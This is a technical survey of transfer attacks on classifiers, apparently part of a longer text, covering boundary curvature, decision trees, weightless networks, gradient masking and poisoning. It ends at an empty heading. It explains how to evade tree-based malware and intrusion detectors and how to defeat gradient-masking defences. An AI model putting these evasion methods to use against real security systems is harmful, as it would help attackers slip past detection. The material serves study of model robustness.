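A rough calculation suggests that the target's boundaries must be nearly flat, or bend round the input, along typical transferred attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.14 between an ordinary ResNet18 and a VGG16, an angle of about 82 degrees. If the target's boundary is 0.1 away, as is typical of the ordinary network in the table, a perturbation at that angle misses any ball-shaped misclassified region with a radius below about 10. But attacks between those two models succeeded on 71% of images. Flat boundaries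 would be enough to explain this, because the budget of 8/255 allows an l2 length of 1.74, which at an alignment of 0.14 reaches a flat boundary up to 0.24 away. The calculation combines different networks and ignores that the attack was iterative, so it shows only that these figures are compatible with flat boundaries.

Sun estimated curvature further from the image by fitting a circle to the boundary between successive points of an attack, using only the labels that the classifier returns. For CIFAR-10 networks at distances of 1 to 2, the typical curvature of a standard network was about 3 to 15 times that of networks trained to resist attacks (reading the reported logarithms as natural ones). For ImageNet networks, the ratio was about 11 to 22 at distances of 30 to 40 and 3 to 4 at distances of 70 to 80. The method gives the size of the curvature but not its sign, so it cannot show whether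 a robust target's flatter boundary makes it easier or harder to reach with a misaligned attack.

All of these networks are older designs. There appear to be no published measurements of boundary curvature for image classifiers from 2025 or 2026.

### Distances between the boundaries of different models

Transfer also depends on the distance between the decision boundaries of the surrogate and the target. In 2017, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* measured this distance for logistic regression, SVMs and neural networks by moving an input along a straight line and recording where each model's prediction first changed. The gap between the two points is the distance between the boundaries in that direction. The lines led towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, or a random input that the model assigned to another class.

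For most pairs of models and all three kinds of direction, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the boundary. On MNIST, attacks on one neural network crossed its boundary after an average l2 distance of 1.64, and the boundary of a second network was 0.32 away from that point. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. The two distances then add up to 2.27 on average, and the attacks in the study had a length of 5. With SVM surrogates, the gaps in adversarial directions were much larger, probably because the SVM combined a separate classifier for each class.

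These gaps alone do not determine the shape of the target's boundary, because the study did not measure alignment. If both boundaries were 1.64 from the input at their nearest points and the target's was flat, a gap of 0.32 would imply an alignment of about 0.84. A less well-aligned target could produce the same gap if its boundary curved around the input.

The same paper counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool a model. Its method spreads the gradient over as many directions as possible. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If a flat boundary is at distance d, a step of length ε reaches it only if the cosine between the step and the gradient is at least d/ε, so at most (ε/d)² of these directions can work. A flat boundary therefore allows up to 25 directions when the step is five times as long as the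 distance.

With l2 perturbations of length 5, the method found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled a fully connected MNIST network, of which 24.87 also fooled a deeper one. Random perturbations of the same length within the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. On convolutional networks, the method found an average of 15.18 directions on the surrogate, and only 2.24 transferred. The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions comes from one pair of small, fully connected networks.

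The paper also used the Hessian of a surrogate with smooth units to search for perturbations. The Hessian's entries were small, the best perturbation pointed almost exactly along the gradient, and the best one perpendicular to the gradient did not fool the model. So prediction 4 held for this network, at least in a second-order expansion at the clean input. The later CIFAR-10 experiments, which searched for the boundary directly on a much larger network, led to the opposite conclusion.

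Boundaries that agree near the input may still diverge farther away. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) trained a surrogate to imitate other models and found that its single-step attacks transferred well but its multi-step attacks less so. The paper's plots show a small, nearly circular boundary for the surrogate and wide, irregular ones for the models it copied. The paper suggests that the surrogate never learned the parts of their boundaries farther from the input. This is plausible, but a two-dimensional plot shows very little of a boundary in thousands of dimensions, and curvature in the surrogate's loss could also make multi-step attacks transfer poorly.

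Transfer can also fail completely between two vulnerable models, as the 2017 paper showed with a constructed example. Linear and quadratic models were trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and attacks of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The experimenters then altered two central pixels in every image so that their signs were opposite in 3s and the same in 7s. Neither pixel is informative alone, so the linear model did not use them, while the quadratic model could use their product to separate the digits perfectly. Both models remained vulnerable to small perturbations, but neither model's perturbations fooled the other.

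The quadratic model has a curved boundary, but this failure agrees with the linear analysis. The linear model's gradient is almost zero at the two pixels, and the quadratic model's gradient is probably concentrated on them, so the two gradients should be nearly orthogonal.

### Universal perturbations and shared curvature

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model on most images it is added to. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) explain these perturbations by directions in which the model's decision boundary curves around many images. Their theory compares flat and curved boundaries, with every image at distance 1 from its nearest boundary.

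For flat boundaries, they assume that the shortest routes from all the images to their boundaries lie in a space of m dimensions. A perturbation of length √(em)/δ, added or subtracted, then fools the model on all but a share δ of the images (e is 2.718). For curved boundaries, they assume a space of m dimensions in which the boundary bends round almost every image with a curvature of at least κ. A sufficient length is then

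√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the flat bound is about 82. With κ = 0.5, the curved bound is about 1.84, which is less than twice the distance to the nearest boundary. Both are upper bounds, and the flat one may be very loose, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the theory on LeNet. They averaged the Hessians at the boundary points of 100 CIFAR-10 images and kept the most positively curved directions. Random combinations of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length required with random noise. Perturbations built from the shortest routes to the boundary, the method that follows from the flat theory, had a lower success rate.

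Different networks also shared some of these directions. The curved directions of LeNet and NiN overlapped much more than random sets of directions would. On ImageNet, a direction computed on CaffeNet met a positively curved boundary in most of the VGG-16 examples shown. An attacker could therefore benefit from the target's curvature without knowing its gradient, as in the example of the correctly classified ball. The evidence is limited to a handful of 2017 networks and, for VGG-16, to a few plotted cross-sections.

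Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, raise two objections to the earlier theory. First, its curvature conditions are hard to check because they refer to the nearest boundary point of an arbitrary input. Second, it guarantees a universal perturbation only within a space aligned with the model's gradients across all inputs. The second objection seems to fit the flat theorem better than the curved one, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the curved theorem assumes nothing about the shortest routes to the boundary.

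Dohmatob and colleagues instead assume that the gradient of the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. For most inputs, the gradient must also have a length of at least β and an alignment of at least α with the attacker's chosen space of directions. Up to a budget of ε = αβ/L, the attack then fools the model on nearly all inputs for which

score / gradient length ≤ αε/2

The left side is the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. For a linear model the limit would be αε, so allowing for curvature halves the distance the attack is guaranteed to cover. In the earlier example, with a gradient of length 2, an alignment of 0.3 and a curvature of 8, the guarantee holds up to a budget of 0.075, half the crossover budget. These quantities are easier to estimate than the curvature at a nearest boundary point, and Dohmatob and colleagues report that their bounds came close to the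 actual fooling rates in experiments.

They also use a ball-shaped misclassified region to show that the limit on the budget is necessary. If the attacker can use only some of the dimensions, no perturbation of any size reaches the ball from some inputs. The guarantee has to cover such cases, so it treats curvature only as an obstacle. It also requires some alignment with the gradient, so it cannot predict the success of an orthogonal attack on a boundary that bends around the input.

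## Decision trees and other classifiers without useful gradients

The linear analysis gives no useful information about a decision tree. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.4, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class label. The output is constant between thresholds, so the gradient size S is zero almost everywhere. Where S is zero, the alignment R with any surrogate is undefined, because computing the cosine requires dividing by the gradient's length.

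The same is true of a random forest, in which many trees vote, and of any other step-function classifier, whose output changes only in jumps. Taken literally, prediction 5 is false for such models. It implies that no perturbation can raise their loss, but a large enough change turns one digit into another. It is still worth testing the weaker claim that a model without a gradient is harder to fool with perturbations computed on other models.

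### The 2016 transfer experiments

Papernot and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST: a neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training images. They attacked each classifier and measured how many of the resulting images each of the five misclassified. For the neural network, logistic regression and nearest neighbours, the attack was FGSM, which could change each pixel by up to 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range.

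The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the attacks, depending on the surrogate. The neural network, which has a usable gradient, was the most resistant, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. Attacks computed on logistic regression fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time, the tree 87.42% of the time, and a voting ensemble of all five models 44.14% of the time. Attacks computed on the tree changed the images far less than the others did (an average l1 size of 1.05%, compared with 11.5%), which may explain some of the lowest rates.

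Even the weaker version of prediction 5 therefore fails. Papernot and colleagues also tested transfer between models of the same kind trained on different data, and there the trees resisted attacks better than logistic regression or neural networks. They suggest this may be because trees have no gradient. But then the tree should also have resisted attacks computed on the other kinds of model. More likely, the small perturbations computed on one tree only just crossed that tree's thresholds, and another tree had different thresholds.

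Perturbations computed on a smooth surrogate cross a tree's boundaries even though the surrogate reproduces those boundaries badly. When Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate each classifier from its outputs, the networks matched only 49% to 63% of the tree's labels, compared with at least 77% for every other kind of target.

The nearest-neighbour classifier resisted attacks from other kinds of model fairly well, although its label has no gradient either. Suppose a is the closest training image of the correct class and b is the closest of a wrong class. The label depends on which of the two is nearer to the input. A perturbation δ changes the difference between the two squared distances by 2δ·(b − a), which is linear in δ and sums contributions from every pixel. This difference changes gradually even though the label changes abruptly. A slight change to one pixel hardly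 affects the difference, whereas in a decision tree it can change the label.

### Jumps instead of slopes

The exact formula for the change in loss, which adds up the target's slope along the path from x to x + δ, holds only if the loss has no jumps. For a step-function classifier, the jumps account for the whole change:

loss at x + δ − loss at x = sum of the jumps at the thresholds that the path crosses

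In a forest, each jump occurs when one or more trees change their vote. If 20 of 30 trees vote for the correct class and 10 for a wrong one, the forest fails once six trees have switched to the wrong class. The loss stays the same until the first tree switches, so the gradient at the clean input doesn't measure how close the input is to that switch.

The surrogate's gradient can still guide the attack. If a linear score is rounded down to the nearest 0.1, the rounded score has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but when the original rises by 1, the rounded score also rises by 1, to within 0.1. A perturbation that follows the original's gradient therefore raises both scores. A forest with many thresholds may behave similarly, since it was trained on the same kind of data as the surrogate and so learned which pixels tend to be brighter in each class. The attack succeeds if the surrogate's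 gradient pushes input values across nearby thresholds in the direction that reduces the votes for the correct class.

### Counting the thresholds within the budget

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version of this account for classifiers that store patterns instead of learning weights. WiSARD, the basic kind, first turns each pixel into a few bits. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.7 becomes 1110 because it reaches the first three. The classifier reads the bits in fixed groups and, during training, records which patterns occur in each group for each class. To classify a new image, it counts, for each class, the groups whose pattern was recorded in training, and picks the class with the highest count.

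A perturbation has no effect unless it moves some pixel across a threshold. Coutinho and colleagues define the threshold exposure of an input as the number of thresholds within reach of an l-infinity budget ε:

H = number of thresholds τ with |xⱼ − τ| ≤ ε, summed over all input values xⱼ

Suppose an input has two values, 0.34 and 0.74, with the same four thresholds for each and a budget of 0.07. The first value can move between 0.27 and 0.41, and the second between 0.67 and 0.81. Only the threshold 0.4 lies in the first interval and only 0.8 in the second, so H is 2 and at most two bits can change.

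The direction also matters because both thresholds lie above the current values. Raising both values by 0.07 turns the codes 1000 and 1110 into 1100 and 1111, while lowering both changes nothing. With a budget of 0.05, H is zero and no perturbation has any effect.

Changed bits lead to a wrong answer only if they change enough of the counts. Let q be the number of groups that contain at least one exposed bit, and let Δ be the lead of the predicted class over its closest rival. Each changed group can lower the leader's count by at most one and raise the rival's by at most one. The prediction is therefore certain to survive every perturbation within the budget if

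Δ > 2q

In the example, a lead of five is enough if the two exposed bits belong to different groups, and a lead of three is enough if they share a group. Coutinho and colleagues prove this certificate only for the standard WiSARD, not for variants that compress the memories or count how often a pattern occurred.

A similar guarantee holds for a forest under an l-infinity budget. A tree can change its vote only if some threshold on the input's current path is within the budget of the input's value for that feature. If q trees have such a threshold, no perturbation within the budget can overturn a lead of more than 2q votes.

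The certificate probably covers few images at the budgets that transfer studies use. The standard classifier in these experiments uses 50 groups of 48 bits. With four thresholds per pixel and a budget of 0.15, about 10.3% of the pixels in MNIST test images can change their code, so at least 2.6% of the bits can change. A random group of 48 bits then has about a 71% chance of containing at least one of these bits. That makes q about 36, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 72, but no class can have a count above 50.

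### Transfer rates by encoding

Coutinho and colleagues trained a surrogate, a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate the weightless classifier's scores. They then computed attacks on the surrogate with a budget of 0.15 in the l-infinity norm. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the target, counting only images that it had classified correctly and whose perturbed versions fooled the surrogate.

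| Attack | 1 threshold per pixel | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.87% | 7.09% | 21.15% | 23.61% |
| Iterative | 8.69% | 13.57% | 30.99% | 35.66% |
| Iterative with momentum | 7.43% | 15.00% | 25.45% | 39.68% |
| PGD from a random start | 4.18% | 8.22% | 17.12% | 30.80% |

The transfer rate varied by a factor of four to seven with the number of thresholds, but the target's accuracy on clean images stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%. The attacks fooled the surrogate on 89% to 95% of images in every case. The linear analysis predicts the same result for all four encodings, since the target's gradient is zero in each.

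Exposure explains the direction of the trend but not its size. In the MNIST test set, 81% of pixels are black. With evenly spaced thresholds, the lowest one is within 0.15 of black only when each pixel has at least six, because 1/7 is about 0.143. The share of pixels that can change their code is 2.9%, 6.1% and 10.3% with one, two and four thresholds, and 100% with six. Yet going from four thresholds to six raised the FGSM rate by only about 2.5 percentage points. H limits how many bits can change, but most of the newly exposed thresholds evidently had little effect on the outcome.

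The low rates for coarse encodings do not show that those classifiers are robust. Coutinho and colleagues also ran a search that queries the target directly, with an l2 budget of 3. On the correctly classified images among the first 200, it succeeded 60.2% of the time with one threshold per pixel and 94.8% with six. The choice of norm explains part of the difference between these results and those of the transferred attacks. An l-infinity budget of 0.15 cannot move a black pixel across a threshold at 0.5, whereas an l2 budget of 3 can move 36 of them that far.

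Badly placed thresholds can make a classifier vulnerable to random noise, which under the linear analysis should do little damage even to a target with steep slopes. BTHOWeN, a related weightless network, places its thresholds close together around each pixel's average value in the training data. If a pixel averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its four thresholds lie between about 0.76 and 0.84, so changing the pixel from 0.75 to 0.85 flips all four bits. Adding or subtracting 0.1 at random from every pixel cut BTHOWeN's accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%, no better than guessing among ten digits. With evenly spaced thresholds and no other change, the network's accuracy under this noise was 94.33%.

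### Random forests and the choice of norm

Demontis and colleagues included two random forests of 30 trees among the targets in their digit experiments. The high correlations between alignment and transfer came only from the differentiable models, so they are not evidence about forests. Attacks from most of the other models fooled the forests at small l2 budgets.

Demontis and colleagues found a tree that classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise. The attack raised this pixel from 0 to 0.028, about seven of the 255 brightness steps, which changed the classification from 9 to 8. A single step would have been enough, because the smallest brightness above black is 1/255, or about 0.004. The training procedure takes its thresholds from values that occur in the data. If a pixel is mostly black in one class and mostly white in the other, the threshold can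 end up very close to black or white.

On the Android apps in DREBIN, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features, the forests were much more robust than on digits. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of input values that each attack changes. The l2 attack on digits changes almost every pixel, so it very probably changes at least one that each tree tests. The l1 attack on apps changes so few features that many trees test none of them. If the attacker chose 30 features at random and a tree tested 59 on its path (the greatest depth in one of the DREBIN forests), the chance that the tree tested at least one changed feature would be about 30%. The true chance may be higher, since the attacker and the trees both tend to use informative features.

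The position of the thresholds also matters. Adding an Android feature uses one unit of the l1 budget, but on digit images a single brightness step is enough to cross a threshold at 0.002. An l1 budget of just over 3 would be enough to raise all 784 pixels by one step. The l1 attack that is optimal for a linear loss would instead use that budget to change about three pixels, those with the largest gradient entries, from black to white, so it can be a poor attack on a forest.

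The norm affects the outcome largely by determining how the attacker spreads the perturbation budget. Many small changes work better when thresholds lie close to the data, and a few large ones work better when thresholds lie further away. Random-noise tests by Coutinho and colleagues fit this explanation. The tests compared changes of exactly 0.1 per pixel, with an l2 length of 2.8 before clipping, with Gaussian noise of length 3, which changes some pixels by much more than 0.1. Against BTHOWeN's closely packed thresholds, the uniform changes were slightly more damaging, reducing accuracy to 10.12%, compared with 13.14% for Gaussian noise. With evenly spaced thresholds, Gaussian noise was more damaging, leaving accuracy at 91.88%, compared with 94.33% for the uniform changes.

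### How close the nearest mistake really is

The smallest perturbation that changes a tree model's prediction can be computed exactly, but the time required can grow very quickly with the model's size. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) report the sizes of these perturbations, computed with a method by Kantchelian and colleagues, and compare them with results from their own faster approximation. They tested random forests and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. The table gives the average exact distances for MNIST.

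| Model | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, ordinary training | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Boosted trees, trained to resist attacks | 0.270 | 0.670 |
| Random forest, ordinary training | – | 0.018 |

An l2 distance of 0.018 corresponds to changing a single pixel by fewer than five brightness steps. The 2017 figure for attacks on an MNIST neural network was 1.64, although that is not an exact minimum. Ordinary tree ensembles can therefore be extremely fragile despite their flat output. Robust training increased the l-infinity distance for boosted trees by a factor of about 19, so their robustness depends heavily on where training puts the thresholds.

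These distances make the high error rates of the 2016 decision tree less surprising. The FGSM budget of 0.25 was about 18 times the average l-infinity distance for ordinary boosted trees, although a single tree may differ from an ensemble. Some attacks of that size still failed. A perturbation from a surrogate crosses many thresholds at once, and some of those crossings move votes back to the correct class. The exact search finds only the few crossings needed to change the prediction.

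### Malware and intrusion detectors in 2026

Forests are common in computer security, where the inputs are tables of measurements. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a forest of 200 trees that detects malicious Windows programs from 30 features. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) attacked a forest that sorts network connections into 12 classes, also from 30 features. Coutinho and colleagues tested weightless classifiers on three intrusion-detection datasets. All three studies used neural networks as surrogates. The table gives their results for FGSM.

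| Study | Surrogate's training | l-infinity budget | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alevcan and colleagues | On the forest's own answers | 0.01 standard deviations | Error rises from 11.8% to 18.9% |
| Alevcan and colleagues | On the forest's own answers | 0.15 standard deviations | Error rises from 11.8% to 52.9% |
| Raj and colleagues | On the same data as the forest | 0.01 standard deviations | Error rises from 0.02% to about 73% |
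| Coutinho and colleagues | On the target's scores | 0.3 of each feature's range | Accuracy of standard WiSARD falls by 36 percentage points on average |

At a budget of 0.01 standard deviations, the malware forest lost 7 percentage points of accuracy and the intrusion forest lost 73. This could be because the intrusion forest's thresholds are closer together. It was trained on about 985,000 connections, while the malware forest was trained on fewer than 10,000 programs and its trees were limited to a depth of 15. With more data, a tree can make more splits at closer intervals, so more thresholds lie within a given budget.

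The intrusion forest's features, which include each connection's identification number and timestamp, may also have contributed. If all attacks of one kind took place in one session, a tree could recognise them by the time of day, which would help explain both the near-perfect accuracy on clean data and the collapse. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a budget of 0.01 would shift them by about 14 minutes.

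The surrogate in the intrusion study (which the paper calls a convolutional network, though its layers are fully connected) kept 95.5% accuracy under the same FGSM attack, while the forest misclassified about 73% of the perturbed connections. Most of the perturbations that fooled the forest therefore did not fool the surrogate, so a conditional transfer rate, which counts only perturbations that fool the surrogate, would leave them out.

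The intrusion tests by Coutinho and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much the surrogate's gradient contributed for weightless classifiers. Random changes of 0.3 to every feature lowered the standard classifier's accuracy by 24.5 percentage points, about two thirds of the loss under FGSM with the same budget. These averages cover many settings, half of which used the closely packed thresholds that make BTHOWeN so sensitive to noise. With evenly spaced thresholds, random changes may produce a smaller share of the FGSM loss.

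In the malware study, FGSM caused a higher error rate than PGD at every budget, peaking at 52.9% compared with 45.2% for PGD. Alevcan and colleagues argue that PGD overfits the surrogate, but their figures give this little support, because they imply that PGD was no better than FGSM even at fooling the surrogate. They report each attack's success rate on the forest and the ratio of that rate to its success rate on the surrogate. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, although the paper describes this rate as rising with the budget.

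A simpler explanation is that PGD probably crossed fewer thresholds. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, while PGD's perturbations were on average 21% shorter in the l2 norm. But FGSM does not transfer better to every step-function target. In the digit experiments by Coutinho and colleagues, the plain iterative attack transferred better than FGSM for every encoding. The significance test in the malware study (p = 0.001) also treats the eight budgets as independent observations, although they all involve the same forest, surrogate and test programs.

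A detector can miss most attacks and still have high overall accuracy if most of the traffic is harmless. This happened on CICIDS, one of the three intrusion datasets, where the standard weightless classifier averaged 84% accuracy on perturbed inputs but labelled 85% of the malicious samples as normal.

All three studies changed numbers in the feature table rather than producing a working program or real network traffic. These numbers included yes-or-no flags, counts and protocol codes, which cannot take fractional values. Alevcan and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound. Raj and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly make changes of this size to the timing, size and number of packets, but their argument does not cover features such as the identification number.

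## When a transferred attack beats a direct one

Prediction 3 is that a transferred attack never raises the target's loss more than a direct attack with the same budget. This is true of every classifier, linear or not, if the direct attack is the best possible one, because an attacker who knows everything about the target can try any perturbation within the budget, including one computed on a surrogate. But real direct attacks usually follow the target's gradient, and on some targets this doesn't find an effective perturbation.

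Researchers use the term gradient masking when a model's gradients do not help an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. One cause is a loss that curves sharply near the data, so that the gradient at the clean input points away from the useful direction. Another is a discrete or random component, which makes the gradient zero or very noisy. An attacker can still get a good direction from a surrogate model without these features.

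### A dip next to the input

In this example, the target has a single input value, which the attacker may change by up to 0.5 from its clean value of 0. The table gives the target's loss at six points, and the loss is linear between neighboring points.

| Input | −0.5 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

The loss mostly rises from left to right with a slope of 1, but it has a small dip at 0.02. The clean input lies on the left side of the dip, where the slope is −2. A single-step direct attack therefore moves left by the full budget and lowers the loss from 0.97 to 0.50. An iterative attack with very short steps also moves left and gets stuck on the small peak at −0.01, where the loss is 0.02 higher than at the clean input. If a smoother surrogate has learned the general rise but not the dip, its gradient points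 right, so the transferred attack raises the target's loss to 1.50.

The linear analysis gets the sign of the loss change wrong for both single-step attacks. It uses the slope of −2 to predict that the direct attack raises the loss by 1.0 and the transferred attack lowers it by 1.0. The direct attack actually lowers the loss by 0.47, and the transferred attack raises it by 0.53.

A direct attacker can escape the dip by first taking a small random step, to −0.1 or 0.1. The slope is 1 at both points, so the attack uses the remaining 0.4 of its budget to move right and ends at 0.3 or 0.5.

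### Single-step adversarial training

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found this kind of curvature in ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks. Adversarial training ideally uses the worst perturbation within the budget, but finding it takes many gradient steps, so early large-scale versions used a single-step attack instead. A network can then reach a low training loss either by becoming robust to every perturbation within the budget or by curving its loss near the data so that the single-step attack produces only weak perturbations.

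They tested an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained this way, and an Inception ResNet v2 that they trained with the same setup. The attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, with an l-infinity budget of 16/256. The table gives the percentage of images that each target misclassified. The transferred attacks came from four surrogates.

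| Target | Clean | Direct | Transferred | Direct, random step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 35.1 to 43.8 | 80.0 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0 | 26.6 | 35.2 to 36.3 | 64.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 30.8 to 38.0 | 56.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8 | 21.4 | 25.7 to 31.0 | 37.5 |

The direct attack beat every transferred attack on the ordinary networks, consistent with prediction 3, but lost to all of them on the adversarially trained networks. On these networks, the best transferred attack raised the error rate above its clean-image level by about three times as much as the direct attack did for Inception v3, and seven times as much for Inception ResNet v2.

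The direct attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3 was weak even though that network had larger gradients than the ordinary one. Its average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so the linear analysis would predict a stronger direct attack. But the single-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% on the ordinary network.

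Adversarial training also made attacks computed on the networks weaker against undefended models, so the networks had not just learned to recognise the perturbations they trained on. An ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the attacks computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 39.2% of those computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

In the attack in the table's last column, the attacker uses half the budget on a random step and then computes the gradient. This raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, far above the rate under any transferred attack. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3% on this network, so a random first step worked better than one along the gradient. The random step also helped against the ordinary networks, which suggests that they have a milder form of the same curvature. However, it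 made attacks transfer less well, perhaps because half the budget goes to changes that have little to do with either model.

Training on the random-step attack did not solve the problem, since a small MNIST network trained this way kept over 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps. Tramèr and colleagues had more success training on perturbations from other, fixed networks, which the network in training cannot weaken. With three such networks, the single-step attack on Inception v3 again reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss. Low-compute adversarial training remains unstable, and *SORA* (2026) describes resource-intensive tuning as a frequent response to sudden collapses in robustness.

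### Discrete and random components

Some defences remove the gradient by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences, all from one machine-learning conference, that were claimed without formal proof to resist direct attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

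Many of these defences process the image before passing it to an ordinary network. If p is the processing step and f is the network's loss, then by the chain rule the gradient of f(p(x)) is the gradient of f at p(x) multiplied by the derivative of p. Suppose p rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the product is also zero almost everywhere, even though the network's own gradient is usable.

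Over longer distances, though, the rounded pixel follows the original, so its average slope is about 1. The attacker can therefore replace the derivative of p with 1:

∇ₓ f(p(x)) ≈ ∇f at the point p(x)

More generally, an attack can replace the discrete component with any differentiable function that stays close to it. The function's slope approximates the component's average slope over the distances that matter to the attack. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

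Athalye and colleagues run the real component on the forward pass and use the stand-in only to compute the gradient. Against two defences, using the stand-in on the forward pass too worked much less well or not at all, probably because the gradients are then computed at inputs that the network never receives.

If a defence has random components, the attacker can instead average the gradient over several random draws. When a defence resizes the image at random, for example, the gradient from one draw is the average gradient plus noise. Suppose the average gradient has length 1 and the noise has length 3. In thousands of dimensions the two are nearly perpendicular, so a single draw has a cosine of 0.32 with the average gradient. Averaging ten independent draws cuts the noise to 0.95 and raises the cosine to 0.73. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws to attack a network that randomly switches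 off units, and reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an l-infinity budget of 0.031.

| Defence | What masks the gradient | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Discrete encoding | 80% | 30% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | Discrete and random processing | over 60% | 0% |
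| Random resizing and padding | Random processing | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long computation that "purifies" the image | 46% | 9% |

A transferred attack revealed gradient masking in thermometer encoding, a defense that turns pixels into bits much as the weightless classifiers tested by Coutinho and colleagues do. Its designers wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported 80% accuracy under their own direct attack but only 67% under attacks transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model.

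Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit of the encoding with a ramp that rises with the pixel's brightness, and accuracy fell to 30%. A model adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The original evaluation had overstated accuracy by 50 percentage points. The transferred attack showed that the evaluation was wrong, but it accounted for only 13 of those points.

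### Poisoning attacks

Demontis and colleagues found transferred attacks that beat direct ones in their poisoning experiments too. The attacker added up to 125 harmful digits to a training set of 500, and adjusted each one to raise the retrained model's loss on a separate validation set. For some pairs of models, the target's error rate was higher when the attacker computed these digits on a surrogate instead of the target itself.

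Their explanation is that a smoother surrogate can lead the attack to a better local peak of the target's loss. The poisoned digits support this. Attacks computed on weakly regularised models barely changed the digits, as if they had stopped at a nearby peak, while attacks computed on strongly regularised models changed them visibly.

The best surrogates in these experiments generally had about the same level of regularisation as the target, and for SVMs a more variable loss even made the surrogate better, so smoothness was not the main factor. The attack also maximised the loss on validation data, while the ratio compares error rates on separate test data. The ratio could therefore be slightly above one even if the direct attack had found the highest possible validation loss.

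### Gradient estimates on tree ensembles

An attacker who can query a model but not inspect it can estimate the gradient from small changes to the input. For each input value j, the estimate is

(loss at x + h·eⱼ − loss at x) / h

where eⱼ changes only that value and h is a small step. On a tree ensemble, the estimate is zero unless the step happens to cross a threshold.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) compared ZOO, an attack of this kind, with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. The targets were random forests and boosted trees (XGBoost) that detect phishing sites or malicious network traffic. The table gives accuracy averaged over l-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, so a higher number means the model looks more robust.

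| Dataset | Boosted trees, ZOO | Boosted trees, Square Attack | Forest, ZOO | Forest, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.654 | 0.492 |

On the phishing data, ZOO barely lowered the boosted trees' accuracy from its clean value of 0.981. With 48 features, ZOO used 980 queries per input at each budget, while Square Attack used 150, so a lack of queries doesn't explain the result. Increasing ZOO's iterations from 20 to 200 made no difference. A larger finite-difference spacing h might help more, because a measurement that never reaches a tree's threshold gives zero however often it is repeated.

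This comparison shows how a direct attack can be weak enough for a transferred one to beat it, though it doesn't test transfer because both attacks query the target directly. ZOO worked better on forests, which Rajhans and Khawarev attribute to averaging many trees, since this makes the output change less abruptly.

### Quantised and spiking networks

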